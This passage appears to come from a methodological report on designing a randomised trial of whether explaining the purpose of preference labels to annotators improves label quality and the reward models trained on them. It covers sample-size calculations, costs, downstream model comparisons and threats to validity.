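Annotators' time is better treated as a resource used than as a sign of care. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under nine. They spent about as long on tweets they all agreed about as on tweets they all labelled differently.

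The programme also needs to record who leaves. Suppose 33 of 99 annotators click at random and the other 66 get 5 per cent of gold questions wrong, for an overall error rate of 20 per cent. If the message leads 11 of the random clickers to quit, the rate falls to 16 per cent, although nobody has become more careful. The programme may welcome that result but should know that it came from people quitting. It can check by looking at how accurately those who left had answered gold questions before the trial.

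Finally, the programme should compare how often each group picks the longer, more flattering or more cautious answer, which it can do because everyone judges the same pairs.

### How many annotators the trial needs

Suppose the error rate is 20 per cent without a message and the programme hopes to detect a fall to 16 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference when none exists, and wants an 80 per cent chance (the trial's power) of detecting a fall of this size if it is real. These choices correspond to the constants 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of labels per group:

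n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.84)/(0.20 − 0.16)² ≈ 1,440

The formula assumes independent labels, but 50 labels from one careless person provide less information than single labels from 50 people. If each annotator answers m gold questions and any two of her answers have correlation ρ, the programme must multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45, so each group needs about 4,980 answers, or 100 annotators.

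| Gold questions per annotator | Annotators per group | Gold answers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 209 | 2,090 |
| 20 | 141 | 2,810 |
| 50 | 100 | 4,980 |
| 100 | 86 | 8,590 |

Extra questions can't fully replace extra people. Even with unlimited gold questions, each group would need at least 72 annotators.

Some published comparisons are far smaller. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) compared three ways of recording preferences, with five annotators each, and reports that its own method raised agreement by 17.9 per cent over a simple choice between two answers. With a correlation of 0.05, annotators' error rates typically differ from the average by about nine percentage points. The average error rates of two groups of five annotators with identical instructions would then differ by at least four points about half the time, however many labels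 each person gave.

The true correlation may also be higher than 0.05. If 40 per cent of annotators always click at random and the rest never make mistakes, the error rate is still 20 per cent, but the correlation is 0.375 and each group needs about 560 people. The programme should estimate the correlation from past gold answers before choosing a sample size.

Adjusting for annotators' past scores can also make the trial smaller. If error rates are stable and each annotator has already answered 50 gold questions, the main example needs about 48 people per group instead of 100. Testing both the message and the feedback requires more people, because a stricter 2.5 per cent significance level for each comparison raises the number per group from 100 to about 120.

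A four-point fall is an ambitious target, because telling annotators the medical purpose in the cell-labelling experiment improved accuracy by only 0.7 points. Detecting a two-point fall would take about 415 annotators per group. If a trial with 100 per group finds no clear difference, the message may still have a small benefit.

### The price of a better label

If the errors are random, the information in each label is proportional to (1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate. Reducing the error rate from 20 to 16 per cent raises this from 0.36 to 0.46, so the same labels carry as much information as 28 per cent more labels at the old error rate. On a job of 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, the improvement is therefore worth about $1,420, the cost of buying that many extra labels.

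In a trial with three groups of 100 annotators, where each annotator answers 50 gold questions, the programme spends $7,500 on 15,000 answers it already has. If the message works as hoped and costs nothing to send, the programme recovers the $7,500 after about 53,000 more labels. A large programme could do that within one project. A small supplier would do better to buy more labels, or to send an honest message without testing it.

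If the message makes annotators take 15 per cent longer and the programme pays by the hour, the 28 per cent gain in information per label shrinks to about 12 per cent per dollar.

These calculations don't apply to systematic errors. If the message stops annotators from always picking the longer answer, it could be worth much more than $1,420, and the only way to find out is to look at the model.

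### From labels to a trained model

If gold questions make up a tenth of the work, each group of 100 annotators also produces 45,000 ordinary labels. The developer can train a small reward model on each group's labels, using the same pairs and training settings for every group.

Kern and colleagues' study is a good example to follow at this stage too. They trained separate versions of BERT, a small language model, on each layout's labels for 2,250 of the tweets, and tested every version on every layout's labels for the other 750. They repeated the training ten times to average out chance differences between runs. No layout was clearly best. Against the pooled test labels, the model trained on single-screen labels was the least accurate at detecting offensive language (77.2 per cent, compared with 79.2 to 80.2 per cent for the others), but was in the middle of the range for hate speech.

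The choice of test labels also mattered, because models were worse at predicting offensive language but better at predicting hate speech when the test labels came from the single-screen layout. If a developer tests each reward model only on its own group's labels, the group whose labels are easiest to predict may look best. The developer should test every model on all the groups' labels, and on pairs that trusted judges have labelled separately.

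Trusted judges can be expensive. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images, used three experts per example, each at $250 an hour. If each expert needs three minutes per pair, 500 pairs would cost almost $19,000, more than all the gold answers in the trial. The researchers got better agreement by asking experts to focus on major errors and omissions.

Even 500 pairs may be too few to reveal a small improvement. If two reward models choose different answers in 50 of the 500 pairs, one model must be right in at least 33 of those for chance to be an unlikely explanation. That would be a lead of 3.2 percentage points in accuracy, and a 28 per cent gain in information might produce a smaller lead.

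The developer can look for that gain more directly by training on growing shares of each group's labels. Kern and colleagues did this and found that BERT at first learned to recognise hate speech less efficiently from the labels collected with one layout. If the message adds 28 per cent more information, a reward model trained on 10,000 labels from the message group should do about as well as one trained on 12,800 from the group without it. Each model should use labels from a different random selection of annotators, because retraining on the same people's labels doesn't remove the effect of chance in who joined which group.

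To compare behaviour, the developer can have one main model write 16 answers to each of many new prompts and let each reward model pick its favourite. This costs much less than training three chatbots, although full training may exaggerate differences that this method shows only faintly. The developer can count compliments, refusals and words in the chosen answers, then ask people which answers are better without telling them which group's labels were used to choose each one. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* used a similar blind comparison, with three people judging answers to 150 prompts in random order. With 150 prompts, a win rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of eight percentage points. Detecting a true win rate of 55 per cent would take about 780 prompts.

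### The closest existing trials

No published trial appears to have told only some annotators what their labels were for, trained a model on each group's labels and compared the results, and none appears to have tested the effect in a deployed chatbot. AI companies may have run such trials privately. The experiments in which people knew they were training an AI, including those by Klockmann and colleagues, mainly report how people's choices changed.

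The nearest published work taught people how to compare options but didn't teach them why their comparisons mattered. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare short routes that a vehicle took across a grid, gaining or losing points along the way. In one experiment, they taught ten people to prefer the route that earned more points and ten others to prefer the route with the better decisions. A third group of ten got no such training. Each trained group's labels fitted the rule it had learned better than the untrained group's labels did.

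The researchers then used the labels to train programs to drive. Labels from people who had learned to judge decisions produced near-optimal driving more often than untrained people's labels did. Labels from people who had learned to count points led to comparatively poor driving. Both groups' labels had changed as intended, but only the first group's clearly improved the driving. The study used a simple game and had ten people per group, so it is weak evidence about chatbots, but it is a good reason to test the models trained on the labels as well as the labels themselves.

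*Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) summarises a study in which annotators became slightly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as the task went on. A trial should therefore give each annotator the items in a different random order and compare groups at the same point in the task.

### How a trial can mislead

The effect may wear off. If a message lowers error by four points in the first week and the effect then halves every week, the average reduction over four weeks is 1.9 points. A one-week trial would give a figure more than twice as high. The programme should run the trial for about as long as annotators normally stay and report each week separately.

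Annotators may also pass the message on to colleagues in the group that wasn't given one. If a quarter of that group hears it and responds in the same way, a true difference of four points would be measured as three, and the programme would need about 180 people per group instead of 100. It could assign whole teams to the same group, but people in a team tend to work alike, so this also requires more annotators. Forbidding annotators to discuss the message would reduce its spread but involve more secrecy. Asking everyone at the end what they thought their labels were for would show how far the message had spread.

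Annotators who care about their scores may learn to recognise gold questions, especially if the programme reuses them. Their error on gold questions would then fall even if they were no more careful with other labels. The programme can check by having trusted annotators relabel a few hundred ordinary pairs from each group. If the message lowers error only on gold questions, annotators have probably learned to spot them.

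The hardest result to interpret is a fall in gold error alongside a change in what people prefer. In their work on gold-question bonuses, Liu and colleagues represent an annotator's commitment as a number θ that multiplies the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula. At θ = 1 she follows the formula fully, and at θ = 0 she chooses at random. For two answers one point apart, raising θ from 0.5 to 1 increases the better answer's share from 62 to 73 per cent. More care of this kind strengthens the group's existing preferences but can't reverse them.

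Suppose the group without a message picks the flattering answer in 55 per cent of pairs and the message group picks it in 45 per cent. Either the message has stopped people from taking a shortcut that favoured flattery, or it has changed what they want from a chatbot. Separate scores for the gold questions where the flattering answer is right and for the other gold questions can show whether the group without a message was taking the shortcut. If both groups do equally well on both kinds of question, the message has probably changed what annotators choose rather than how carefully they read. Whether the new choices are better depends on whose judgement the developer wanted, which the developer should write down before seeing the results.
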